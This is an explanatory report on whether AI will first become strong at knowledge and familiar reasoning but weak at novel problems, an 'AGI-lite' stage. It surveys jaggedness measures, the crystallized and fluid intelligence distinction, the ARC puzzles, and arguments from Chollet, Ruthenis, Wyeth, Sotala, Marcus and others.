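# Will AI first be strong at reasoning and facts but weak at novel problems?

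## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ. Some forecasters expect AI to pass first through an intermediate stage, in which systems would know a vast number of facts and reason well with established methods but do badly on problems unlike anything in their training. "AGI-lite" is an informal label for such a system. Forecasters disagree about whether this stage exists and whether it would last long enough to matter.

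Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, had roughly this profile. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) compared it with people on two tests. On AIME 2025, a competition for strong American high-school mathematicians, the model scored 13.2 out of 15. This was 1.99 standard deviations above the human average of 6.24, even though that average comes from a much more select group of people than the average on the second test. The second test, ARC-AGI-1, is a set of small colored-grid puzzles, each with its own rule that the test-taker must infer from a few examples. Gemini solved 41% of these, 1.02 standard deviations below the human average of 64.2%. Morris and colleagues use these figures to illustrate their method and do not endorse either test.

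They use "jaggedness" for such a profile, in which a model performs some tasks at an expert level but fails at others that most people find simple. People's skills are uneven too, so the term applies only where a model's pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from the human one.

### What training supplies

A large language model gets its abilities in two main phases. In the first, pretraining, it learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. After each guess, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct word more likely next time. Predicting well takes knowledge of the subject as well as grammar. For example, a model needs some chemistry to continue a chemistry textbook. Musser's September 2026 article, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, considers language special for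 this reason. In his view, a system that masters language can take on an open-ended range of other tasks.

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks and receives a score for each attempt, and the algorithm makes the more successful kinds of attempt more likely. Mathematics and programming suit this method because a computer can often check the answer. RL has also done much to improve step-by-step reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, testing approaches and backtracking when they fail. Scoring the final answers can be enough to produce this reasoning, without anyone writing example steps for the model to copy.

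A model's internal numbers normally stay fixed after deployment. The model can pick up a rule from the text it is given and use it during a session, but it then loses the rule. Continual learning would require more than this, because it means lasting improvement from experience after deployment.

Coverage is the range of tasks for which training supplied relevant examples or knowledge. Researchers call a task in-distribution if it is similar to the training material and out-of-distribution if it is not. They disagree about where the boundary lies, partly because developers seldom publish their training data and partly because tasks that look different can share an underlying structure.

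*EsoLang-Bench* (2026) keeps the structure of its problems the same but changes the surface, in this case the programming language. It tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 80 programming problems at four levels of difficulty. When the models could answer in Python or JavaScript, the best of them solved every problem. In esoteric languages, which hobbyists design as curiosities and hardly anyone uses for real work, the best result was 11.2%, or nine problems out of 80, in Befunge-98, whose programs run across a two-dimensional grid. The paper concludes that the models had left their pretraining distribution.

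The problems did not change, so they cannot explain the drop, but something other than unfamiliarity might. An esoteric language can be awkward for anyone to write in, and its programs can be long. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) recommends tests that vary unfamiliarity, complexity, program length and access to tools separately. It also raises the problem of contamination, where the training data contains test problems or close variants of them. Public esoteric languages have manuals and sample programs on the web, so a model may have seen a little of them. A cleaner experiment would use a language invented for the test.

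A test score also depends on the model's harness, the software that handles its memory, tools and retries. For example, the agents in the metaprogramming study coped with unfamiliar languages by writing programs that generate other programs, an approach that works only if the model can run code. People's scores also change when they are given a calculator or a search engine.

### Crystallized and fluid intelligence

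In 1943 the psychologist Raymond Cattell drew a similar distinction when he divided general intelligence into two parts. Crystallized intelligence is the use of knowledge and methods already learned, and vocabulary tests are a typical measure of it. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve problems for which one has learned no method, and psychologists often measure it by asking people to find the pattern in abstract figures.

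John Horn, a former student of Cattell's, illustrated the two with a puzzle. A hospital has 100 patients. Some of them, an even number, have one leg and wear a shoe. Half of the rest are barefoot. How many shoes are the patients wearing? Someone who has learned algebra can call the number of one-legged patients *x* and write

*x* + 2 × (100 − *x*)/2 = 100.

A child who has never learned algebra might notice instead that the two-legged people average one shoe each, because half wear two and half wear none. The one-legged patients also average one each, so the answer is again 100, but this time the child had to find the method.

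A correct answer therefore does not show which ability produced it. Horn's puzzle and both its solutions are now on the open web, so a language model could also answer in a third way, by reproducing what it has read.

Applying the distinction to machines raises another difficulty. Horn described crystallized ability as what remains after people apply fluid ability to their experience and culture, so a person's wide knowledge is some evidence of their fluid ability. A model acquires its knowledge from more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so its knowledge is much weaker evidence of fluid ability. This is a good reason to test the two separately, as *A Definition of AGI* (2025) does by scoring general knowledge and "on-the-spot reasoning" as different abilities.

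François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC puzzles, went further in 2019. He proposed to measure intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. His definition, which ARC Prize, the organization behind the ARC tests, still uses, takes account of four things:

- the scope of tasks under consideration
- the system's priors, meaning what its designers built in
- its experience, meaning what it has had the chance to learn from
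- the generalization difficulty of each task, or how far the task lies from that experience

In outline, Chollet's measure gives skill on a task more weight when generalization difficulty is high and less when priors and experience are plentiful. If two systems reach the same score on a new game, one after ten rounds and the other after ten million, they have equal skill, but the first is far more intelligent by this measure. The reasoning is that a developer with unlimited data can make a system skilled at almost any particular task, which hides how well the system generalizes.

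*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word. This matters for forecasting because a system might solve kinds of problems it has never seen and still be a very inefficient learner, having needed a great deal of training to get there. That inefficiency would lower its score on Chollet's measure, but an employer or a government trying to anticipate what the system can do would mostly care that it solved the problems.

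### Applying a method and finding one

"Reasoning" covers both routes through Horn's puzzle, which causes much confusion. A student who recognizes a standard type of integral and carries out twenty correct steps is reasoning. That reasoning may be difficult, but the student did not have to discover the technique. A system could become excellent at long chains of known steps and remain poor at problems where no known step fits. Applying known methods and discovering new ones also overlap. A model that tries six familiar methods in turn and combines two of them has found something, though it invented neither method.

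"Novel" is just as loose. The following four-degree scale was made for this report to sort examples and is not an established measure.

1. **A new instance of a familiar type.** A competition problem in number theory with fresh numbers and a fresh story, solvable by techniques in the training books.
2. **A new combination of known methods.** A program that has to join a route-finding algorithm to a scheduling algorithm in a way no published program does.
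3. **Unfamiliar rules to be learned on the spot.** A game without instructions, whose player has to work out from the screen what the buttons do and what counts as winning.
4. **A new concept or method.** Calculus, at the time when Newton and Leibniz were developing it.

A problem's degree is separate from its difficulty. Nearly everyone can fail to solve a first-degree problem, while many third-degree tasks are easy for a child. The degree also depends on who is solving the problem. Most programmers don't know the rules of Befunge-98, but the few who write it for fun know them well. The line between the second and fourth degrees is open to argument, since one can describe many inventions afterwards as combinations of things already known.

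Training can move a task down the scale. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, a 2025 post, describes simple puzzles, including a sliding-tile puzzle, that reasoning models of the time could not solve. Its author was certain that the models would have no difficulty if developers trained them on such puzzles, but worried that the training they had already received did not carry over to something so easy. Those models are now well out of date, but the same form of argument still applies. Success after targeted training shows that a model can learn a task, but not how it would have done without that training.

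### Labels for the stage in between

AGI-lite has no settled definition and no known originator. Several similar labels are in use, and they do not all describe the same system. "Weak AGI", "baby AGI" and "proto-AGI" come from online discussion, where usage varies; the table gives one published sense of each. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, wrote of "jagged AGI" in April 2025 when discussing OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 (quoted in Willison, 2025). Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, proposed the term "broad, shallow intelligence".

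| Label | What the system can do | What it may lack |
|---|---|---|
| AGI-lite | Knows a great deal and reasons well with familiar methods | Skill at novel problems |
| Weak AGI | Reasons at a human level | Long-term memory, perception, continual learning |
| Baby AGI | Solves novel problems well within the human range, even if below average | Breadth, and average human skill |
| Proto-AGI | Handles any task in any job, including events outside its training | Sentience, or a humanlike mind |
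| Jagged AGI | Outperforms people in enough areas to change how they work | Reliability, so that experts must find out where it works |
| Broad, shallow intelligence | Attempts a very wide range of problems | Depth, reliability, sound reasoning |

Baby AGI is nearly the reverse of AGI-lite, because a system must be able to solve novel problems to qualify. Marcus's label is more pessimistic than AGI-lite. He thinks language models often answer by analogy to the wording of similar problems, and he cites their errors on variants of the river-crossing puzzle. He would therefore not call their reasoning dependable even on familiar problems. Mollick's label concerns reliability across areas of work and has little to do with novelty. He thinks these models can already do some tasks they were not specifically trained for. "Weak AGI" is also easily confused with "weak AI", an older name for systems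 that do one narrow task.

People disagree about AGI in a similar way. OpenAI said that AGI may have arrived or become imminent with its Astra model, released on September 3, 2026. Whether that is plausible depends heavily on the definition. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, has argued that the best systems already surpass some definitions and fall well short of others. Agüera y Arcas dates AGI to the first large language models because they were general, however badly they performed. ARC Prize reserves the term for a system that learns as efficiently as people do. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who popularized the term, told Musser that Astra only did things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark.

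Goertzel's complaint concerns the fourth degree of novelty, and it is debatable whether AGI should require that. Most people never originate a scientific concept, so a definition that requires one excludes most humans, the only general intelligences we know of. The usual reply is that the consequences people associate with AGI, above all rapid scientific and technical change, come from work that most people cannot do. Both points are sound, but they support different thresholds, and a forecast is hard to interpret until its author has chosen one.

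### Order and duration

Expecting an AGI-lite stage involves two claims. The first, about order, is that AI will become strong at knowledge and familiar reasoning before it becomes strong at solving novel problems. The second, about duration, is that the gap will last long enough to matter to someone making plans. The first can be true and the second false if AI becomes strong at novel problems only a few months later.

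According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of minimal AGI*, Legg gives even odds that by 2028 there will be an artificial agent able to handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. He calls this minimal AGI. He expects full AGI, which would include feats such as developing new scientific theories, three to six years after that. This gap differs slightly from the one in the AGI-lite picture, because ordinary people can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game. Minimal AGI would therefore have to manage the third degree of novelty, and Legg expects the fourth to come late.

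Other forecasters roughly agree that AI will be strong at reasoning and facts before it is strong at novel problems, but they expect the gap to be short. *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, written by someone who doubts such timelines, reconstructs their argument that AI is taking on many new tasks and, though it is perhaps still much worse at truly novel or creative ones, research already under way will very soon produce architectures that change this. One of these forecasters puts the chance of a general intelligence that improves itself without limit by 2029 at around 50%. On that timetable, an AGI-lite stage could occur but leave little time to adapt to it.

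The gap between the two tests from the beginning narrowed from one Gemini model to the next. Morris and colleagues convert each score into the number of human standard deviations it lies above or below the human average, capped at three in either direction. They define a model's jaggedness index as the standard deviation of those numbers across tasks, which for two tasks is half the distance between them. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, improved on both tests, reaching 2.29 standard deviations above the human average on the mathematics examination and 0.47 above it on the puzzles, and its index was 0.91.

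Two tests are far too few to settle how long a stage would last, and the fall has more than one possible explanation. The newer model may have become better at unfamiliar problems in general, or its training may have covered more material resembling these puzzles. If it improved in general, progress on one kind of unfamiliar problem should carry over to the next, and the stage could be short. If it improved because of similar training material, developers would have to close each gap separately, and the stage could last as long as people keep bringing models new kinds of problems.

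## The case that such a stage exists

How long the gap between established methods and novel problems lasts depends on what causes it. People who expect an AGI-lite stage trace the gap to the way models learn. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model learns its skills from examples, which may be texts that people wrote or its own scored attempts during training.
2. Examples are plentiful for some tasks, scarce for others and absent for tasks that nobody has ever done.
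3. A model's skill falls as a problem gets further from the examples.
4. Models will therefore become competent at most established tasks before they become competent at unprecedented ones.

The first premise comes close to describing machine learning. The second is hard to deny, because the web contains a huge number of Python programs, very few Befunge-98 programs, and no proofs of open conjectures.

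The argument depends most on the third premise. Almost everyone accepts that skill falls somewhat with distance from the training data, but the argument requires a steep fall. If skill fell gently, a model that had learned existing mathematics could prove new theorems nearly as well as old ones, and there would be no separate stage. Distance is also hard to measure. If researchers conclude that a problem was far from the training data because the model failed it, the premise becomes impossible to refute. In a fair test, they would establish the distance before testing the model, for example by counting the relevant training documents or by inventing the problem.

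Even if all three premises are true, they establish only the order of events. To show that the stage would be long, the argument also needs the premise that developers cannot easily supply the missing examples or find a method that needs fewer of them.

### Familiarity and recombination

François Chollet gives the most developed version of the argument in his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*. He describes a trained network as a curve fitted to data, which gives good estimates between the data points and unreliable ones beyond them. He compares a language model to a database of small text-processing programs learned during training, in which a prompt acts as an address. If a user asks for an explanation in pirate talk of how to sort a list in Python, the model retrieves what it has on sorting and then applies a program that changes the style. Chollet concludes that a model's ability to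 solve a problem depends on how familiar the problem is and not at all on its complexity. This is too strong if taken literally, because a model that makes occasional mistakes will fail more often on a long problem than on a short one, however familiar both are.

For a few months after its release, ChatGPT answered that ten kilos of steel weigh the same as one kilo of feathers. A common trick question online compares one kilo of each, and the model gave the usual answer to that question. Developers later fixed the error. Chollet says that more than 25,000 people work full time reviewing such failures and supplying better answers, but he thinks these fixes don't address the underlying cause.

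He uses arithmetic to illustrate what he thinks is the cause. A network trained on hundreds of thousands of additions usually gives the right sum, but it still makes occasional mistakes because it estimates from similar sums instead of carrying digits. A network that has learned to sort lists of five numbers needs retraining to sort lists of ten, whereas a few lines of Python can sort a list of any length. Current systems can write and run that Python, so a limit of the network is not always a limit of the whole system.

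Chollet's kaleidoscope hypothesis is that the world is built from a fairly small number of recurring patterns, and that people understand new things by recombining patterns they have already met. Someone from the 17th century who saw a jet, for example, might describe it as a large, loud metal bird. On this view, intelligence requires both extracting reusable patterns from experience and recombining them on the spot. Chollet thinks that neural networks can extract patterns, though they need far more data than people do, but that deep learning in its classic form cannot recombine them on the spot. A network that learned to land a rocket on the moon by trial and error might need millions of launches, while engineers can work out the physics and succeed within a few.

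In the same chapter, Chollet concedes that OpenAI's o3 showed the first sign of genuine fluid intelligence in an AI model. This reasoning model, previewed in December 2024, scored well on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by working through each one at length during the test. Chollet adds that the best result cost over $20,000 per puzzle, which counts against o3 under his definition of intelligence as efficient learning. In a remark that Willison quotes, he also calls ARC-AGI-1 the most basic possible test of fluid intelligence, which a system fails only if it can hardly adapt at all. Given his concession about o3, his flat statements that language models cannot recombine what they know are best applied to base models, which have had pretraining but no training in step-by-step reasoning.

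### Knowledge coverage

A technical report published in January 2026 restates the argument for reasoning models. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, argue that "knowledge coverage" still limits how well these models reason. By this they mean how much of the knowledge relevant to a task the pretraining data contained. They think current methods can reliably automate any kind of task that meets two conditions:

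- the pretraining data covers the task well enough
- there is a way to check the work and feed the result back to the system

The second condition matters because of refinement loops (the report's term), in which a system proposes a solution, tests it and uses the result to improve it, many times over. This can find answers the model would never have produced at the first attempt. But the model still has to propose something worth refining, so the loop works only in fields the model already knows well.

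Chollet and colleagues cite AI systems that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and solved every problem at that year's ICPC, a university programming contest. Mathematics and programming are both well documented, and their answers can be checked. These successes fit the coverage thesis, but a general ability to reason would explain them equally well. Telling the two explanations apart requires a field that is poorly documented but whose answers can be checked just as well.

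A comparison The Decoder reported in March 2026 comes a little closer. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game environment for which people had written a harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. But the harness contained human ideas about the first game, so the drop mainly shows that those ideas did not transfer.

The coverage thesis is milder than the textbook's account. Chollet and colleagues accept that reasoning models have some fluid intelligence and can adapt to tasks a little outside their knowledge if the models know the wider field. They also expect AI to produce new scientific results where coverage is good. On the four-degree scale of novelty, they accept that AI can combine known methods in new ways and learn unfamiliar rules to some extent, but not that it can reach the fourth degree. They regard a machine that adapts efficiently enough to produce paradigm-shifting innovation as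 science fiction.

They also say that human reasoning is not bound to knowledge in the same way. This can only be a difference of degree, and the defensible claim is that people can generalize further from less knowledge. A person who has never studied chemistry cannot plan the synthesis of a drug, and by Chollet's own kaleidoscope hypothesis, nobody could cope with a situation that had nothing in common with their past.

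### Points and nets

Thane Ruthenis (2025), in *A Bear Case*, is more pessimistic about how far models generalize. He pictures all possible problems as a space in which similar problems lie close together. He suggests that a model's competence covers separate points in this space, which are the problems whose solutions were in its training data, and a small neighbourhood around each. He accepts that models generalize somewhat beyond their training data, but thinks people overestimate how much because they don't know well what the data contained.

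Ruthenis adapted this picture from Cole Wyeth, a theoretical computer scientist whose own version is more favorable to the models. Wyeth (2025), in *My model of what is going on with LLMs*, compares the knowledge in the training data to a net that is fairly dense but has a measure (mathematical size) of roughly zero. Lines drawn on a sheet of paper have zero area however many there are, but with enough of them, every spot on the sheet is close to a line. Wyeth thinks that almost every question falls outside the net but close to a strand, and that the model answers by extending the reasoning found there. He thinks models sometimes discover the underlying rules too.

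If Ruthenis is right, a model should often fail on problems only slightly different from those it has learned. Wyeth's view implies that it should answer most questions reasonably, but he still expects a lasting gap because he thinks intelligence consists of several distinct functions and language models lack some of them. He suspects that the missing ones include learning efficiently from what is in front of them, retaining what they learn between sessions and planning over long periods.

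Wyeth's main evidence was that language models had made no discoveries. In February 2025 he wrote that they had never done anything important, and that despite absorbing more information than any person could, they had proved no theorem anyone cared about and made no new connection in any science. A reader objected that almost no humans have done such things either. Wyeth replied that the lack of discoveries is more surprising in a system that has absorbed so much information, and that models also could not manage a project that would take an average employee a week or a month. Another reader, Abram Demski, passed on a story about a chemist stuck on one step of a synthesis. A language model explained what was probably going wrong and proposed a change that worked, and the chemist could not find the idea anywhere online. The story is second-hand, but it describes the kind of event Wyeth said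 had never happened.

He also said he would abandon his position completely if an AI were the main contributor to a correct and reasonably interesting paper in pure mathematics or theoretical physics. This makes his version easier to test than most.

Part of Wyeth's explanation was that learning to predict the next word leaves a model almost no way to deliberate over a longer stretch of text. A reader pointed out that a model can reuse the internal calculations it made at earlier words, so training rewards calculations that will help much later. Wyeth agreed that this undermined an important part of his argument. Further discussion restored some of it, because the number of layers in a network limits how many steps it can take in sequence before it must write something down. Reasoning models get past this limit by writing out their intermediate steps. Wyeth doubted that developers could train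 them to do so usefully outside a narrow range of tasks, so his conclusion now rests more on that doubt than on the network's structure.

### Simple failures and templates

In *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, Kaj Sotala asked five models for the shortest solution to the sliding-tile puzzle mentioned earlier, and all of them made illegal moves. GPT-4.5 gave 30 moves as the minimum, although an online solver found a solution with 15. From such failures, which seem absurd in systems with so many other abilities, Sotala concluded that the models would also be unable to handle the novelty that an AGI has to face.

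When he began by asking Claude how to solve such puzzles in general, it described a suitable algorithm. He then gave it the same puzzle, and it wrote and ran a program that found the 15-move solution. The model already had the relevant knowledge but did not apply it until he asked about the method. This is a weakness, but a smaller one than being unable to solve the puzzle, and a developer might correct it without teaching the model anything new about puzzles.

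Sotala saw the same weakness when he asked Claude for a story plot in which federal agents investigate a haunted hospital. Claude suggested that the agents pose as health inspectors. Law-enforcement officers wouldn't need to, but undercover work is common in such stories. Sotala explains failures like this by quoting Ruthenis's idea that language models work from templates. In Ruthenis's account, a language model retrieves the most similar problem it has stored, adjusts some details and solves that, whereas a person builds a detailed model of the actual problem.

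Ruthenis compares the two methods to filling in an irregular outline. A person with a pencil can color it in, while someone with only a box of paper shapes has to make a collage. A bigger box gives a closer fit, and with enough shapes the collage becomes as good as the drawing, but more complicated outlines require much bigger boxes. The argument is about how many templates are needed, since Ruthenis accepts that templates could in principle match human performance. It also explains how models can improve steadily without changing how they work.

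Later successes on Sotala's particular tests, which developers could train for, would not change his view. He said he would reconsider if larger models again began to generalize better at the rate they once had. He was about 70% confident that reasoning models would not change the overall picture, but lowered this to 30% at most after discussion with readers.

### Do people use templates too?

The obvious reply is that people also have strange gaps and fall back on familiar patterns. Sotala recalls thinking during a power cut that he might as well play a video game, before he remembered that this needed electricity too.

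One of his readers tried the sliding-tile puzzle under conditions closer to a model's, working only in text, without drawings or copying and pasting. He lost track of pieces, forgot moves he had made and confused the current position with the target. He eventually found the 15-move solution but was only 80% sure it was right. Someone watching a person solve the puzzle normally would never see most of these errors, because people correct them before writing anything down. The reader then gave the puzzle to o3, which solved it by writing a search program.

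Ruthenis responds to the comparison with people by arguing that human gaps tend to follow the boundaries between subjects, so that someone may be good at law and hopeless at chemistry. A model can be excellent at one task and bad at a very similar one in the same subject, even where any person who could do the first could do the second. If a model's abilities were connected to one another but covered an unusual range, one could say that it was intelligent in an unfamiliar way. Because they are scattered, they look to him more like the contents of a training set.

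This answer identifies the right thing to measure, which is how well success on one task predicts success on its neighbours. But Ruthenis gives no such measurement and relies instead on users' complaints that models are unreliable and hard to predict. The answer also depends on who decides that two tasks are similar. People see spelling a word and counting its letters as closely related, but the two tasks are less alike for a language model, which usually receives text in chunks of several letters.

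### Approximation and intelligence

Marcus makes a related argument but emphasizes reliability more than distance from the training data. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus respond to an essay in *Nature* by Chen and colleagues that claimed AGI had already arrived. The three argue that "AGI" has always meant flexible competence that holds up in new circumstances, and that high scores on known tests show only that a system approximates intelligent behavior increasingly well.

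They support this with a point from psychology, that very different processes can produce the same behavior. Pigeons trained to sort photographs by whether they contain people can also sort new ones, but this does not show that pigeons can reason. The three authors report a similar difference in process between people and language models judging news sources. The models often reached the same verdicts as the people, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models still answered confidently.

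The news experiment supports a claim about overconfidence, not about failure on novel problems. A process unlike the human one might also work well on unfamiliar material. The medical studies they cite are more relevant to AGI-lite, because models became unstable after minor changes to the questions. Those results directly support the third premise and suggest that skill can fall even on problems that differ only slightly from familiar ones.

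Marcus softened his position somewhat in September 2026, after Astra's release. The tests he discussed included ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the organization's standard harness. As it played, Astra wrote itself compact notes on each game's objects and how the controls affected them. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls these symbolic world models, which he had spent nearly a decade urging developers to adopt, and he considers Astra impressive. He still denies that the result proves AGI. He thinks the key question is how robust the ability is, and he expects Astra to do best where answers can be checked and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

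### A lasting limit or a passing one

Chollet, Ruthenis, Wyeth and Marcus have all held that more of the same training will not close the gap, but they differ on what would. Chollet favors program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a program that fits a few examples. The number of possible programs grows too quickly to try them all, so he wants neural networks to guide the search. Wyeth thinks researchers have not yet identified all the missing functions. Ruthenis expects a different approach to AI but does not know what it will be, and he allows that it could be a slight change to existing models. The stage could therefore end suddenly, even if he is right that current methods cannot end it.

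Chollet still held this view in March 2026, when the best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. He said then that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Astra's score came less than six months later, so it counts as real progress by his standard.

Ruthenis, Wyeth and Sotala set out their arguments in 2025, before models like Astra existed, and Ruthenis revised his that same year. In the spring he wrote that if AI solved mathematics, it might invalidate the rest of his predictions. By October he thought language models might automate formal mathematics without becoming generally intelligent, because they can consider far more known theorems and tricks at once than a person can. This is a plausible account of how an AGI-lite system might do research, but it also means that success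 in mathematics would no longer count strongly against his argument.

Gavin Leech, who reviewed the year's progress at the end of 2025, was less certain. He thought models had improved greatly at what developers trained them for, such as programming, but not hugely at everything else. He wrote that this fit with training that brings more tasks in-distribution without making models generalize very far. He put AI's help with research mathematics in the same category because it drew new conclusions from existing facts and techniques, though he added that most human mathematics probably does so too. On his reading, the weakness need not be permanent, since models will fail at fewer tasks if training keeps adding new ones. Chollet and colleagues write that people pay experts to collect knowledge and build automatic checkers, and that this becomes worthwhile in more fields as costs fall.

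Vladimir Nesov, replying to Wyeth, described how the stage could end much sooner. A model good enough at AI research could identify a skill it lacked, generate its own training data and run reinforcement learning to acquire the skill. This would be a clumsy substitute for the way people learn, but it might fill the remaining gaps quickly. Nesov presented this as a possibility, not a forecast. It matters for the second premise because a model that can attempt a new problem and check the results no longer needs examples from others. Examples would then remain scarce mainly where checking is slow or unreliable, as with a scientific theory whose value takes years to become clear.

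## The case against a separate stage

People who doubt that there will be an AGI-lite stage have two different reasons. Some think AI improves at novel problems along with everything else, only more slowly. Others think AI has many unrelated gaps, which "weak at novel problems" describes poorly. The two views are hard to combine, because abilities that improve together don't tend to leave many unrelated gaps.

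### Novelty as a matter of degree

*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a 2024 post, asks whether language models are capable of general reasoning, meaning careful step-by-step thinking that also works in novel situations. Its author was undecided but thought generality was a matter of degree, and that models had already shown more of it than almost anyone expected. Nobody the author knew of had predicted that a model could learn to translate after training on mostly English text. People have limits too. Seven-dimensional tic-tac-toe has simple rules but is extremely hard to play in one's head without a lot of practice. The author therefore thought a fair test of a machine should cover only the kinds of generalization people can manage.

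Novelty comes in degrees as well. Putting a memorized sentence into the past tense may produce a sentence nobody has written before, though it takes almost no invention. Anything beyond looking up a stored answer requires some extrapolation. On this view, no clear line separates filling in gaps from real intelligence. Models extrapolate further than they did a few years ago, though still not as far as some people can.

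Jeremy Howard, a machine-learning researcher, thinks models do badly outside their training distribution. One reply is that the boundary of that distribution is too vague to support the claim. Models can combine features that never appeared together in any training document. If every recombination of what people have written counts as inside the distribution, it is unclear what would count as outside.

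The next step in the argument is that most invention is recombination too. Suppose a problem takes five ideas to solve. While only three exist, someone has to see that those three are relevant and then think of the other two. Once all five are in print, they only need to be combined, which would explain why several groups sometimes solve an old problem at nearly the same time. Language models can draw on more published ideas than any person can, so they should become more useful as the missing ideas appear.

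But combining ideas can be the hard part. There are about eight trillion ways to choose five ideas from a list of 1,000, and nearly all of them are useless, so a system needs good judgment about which combinations are promising or a quick way to check a great many. The argument may also be too broad. People once had no writing or mathematics, and their descendants built microchips without any outside source of new examples. If all of that counts as recombination, even the invention of calculus, then the term no longer helps a forecaster predict which problems a model will solve.

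### The record of failed predictions

Supporters of the continuity view also point to failed predictions. According to the 2024 post, some people in the field argued as late as 2020 that no pure language model would ever correctly complete "Three plus five equals". The author saw a recurring pattern in which someone says language models can never do a task and the next version does it, and cited much of Gary Marcus's writing as an example.

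The post then gave its own examples of models doing badly at rearranging colored blocks, planning trips and meetings, and solving the ARC puzzles. Later that year OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, which did much better on the block puzzles even when researchers disguised the wording. The author added a note at the top of the post calling this significant evidence that language models can reason in general.

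Reliability can explain why an apparent inability disappears so quickly. The post takes this argument from two AI researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 15-step task only 46% of the time (0.95 to the 15th power). At 99% per step, it succeeds 86% of the time. A small improvement in accuracy can therefore look like a new ability. The argument works well for long tasks, but it doesn't explain why a model would fail at a short unfamiliar one.

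The record of failed predictions is also weaker evidence than it looks. People remember the predictions that failed, and developers have good reason to work on the tasks that critics publicize. Each failed prediction was about a particular task, while believers in AGI-lite expect only that models will always be unable to do some other unfamiliar task. Better evidence against them would be models increasingly succeeding at the first attempt on tasks invented after training ended.

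Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude Fable 5.2, its November 2026 model, is substantially better than its predecessors at controlling robots, even on tasks it wasn't explicitly trained for. But Anthropic is describing its own product, and the training data could still have included a lot of related material.

### What a lag concedes

Anyone who says that novel problem solving "only lags" has accepted the claim about order. The remaining disagreement is about duration.

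A short delay in progress on novel problems can look like a lasting weakness. Suppose models always reach a given level on novel problems one year after they reach it on familiar ones. The gap in skill at any moment then equals the past year's progress on familiar problems, so it is widest when progress is fastest. A test at that moment might find that a model performs like an expert on familiar problems and like a beginner on novel ones. The model would look like a clear example of AGI-lite, even though its successor would reach expert level on novel problems a year later. Only repeated tests can distinguish this delay from a lasting weakness.

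The lag might also depend on how novel the problem is. It could be a few months for new combinations of known methods and decades for new concepts. Someone who believes in continuity should expect the lag to stay fairly short even for the most novel problems. If it grows steeply with novelty, it is still true in a sense that AI only lags on novel problems, but this is no longer much of an objection to AGI-lite.

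### Ten abilities instead of two

The second group of doubters would question comparing only familiar and novel problems. *A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors, counts an AI as AGI if its thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as that of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten abilities, using a theory of human intelligence that grew partly out of Cattell's and Horn's work. Each ability is worth 10 points out of 100, which evaluators award for tasks adapted from tests for people.

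| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Of the ten abilities, on-the-spot reasoning is the closest to novel problem solving. GPT-4 scored 8 points for knowledge and 0 for on-the-spot reasoning, which roughly fits AGI-lite, although it also scored 0 in three other areas. GPT-5 scored 9 for knowledge and 7 for on-the-spot reasoning. It scored below 7 on six other abilities, so the AGI-lite label would miss most of its weaknesses. On-the-spot reasoning also gained more points between the two models than any other ability, which supports the view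 that it was only lagging.

The parts of the 7 are less reassuring than the total. GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, for planning and for understanding what other people know. It got only two of the four points for induction, which means discovering the rule behind a pattern, and missed the one point for adaptation, which means working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback on each attempt. Induction and adaptation are the closest to the third degree of novelty, learning unfamiliar rules on the spot, and GPT-5 got two points out of five on them.

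Hendrycks and colleagues say that other weights for the total would be reasonable, and they recommend reporting all ten scores because a total can hide a crippling weakness. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) makes that risk its main objection to averaging the scores. A geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, would give both models zero because neither had any points for memory storage.

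In August 2026 the website of *A Definition of AGI* still listed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so it had none for the models of 2026. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) covers some newer models with a different set of tests. It first reports how six models from 2024 or slightly earlier did on a standard human intelligence test. All six scored at least 139 for working memory, where the human average is 100. On matrix reasoning, which involves finding the missing piece of a visual pattern, five of the six scored at the 0.1st percentile, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached the 25th.

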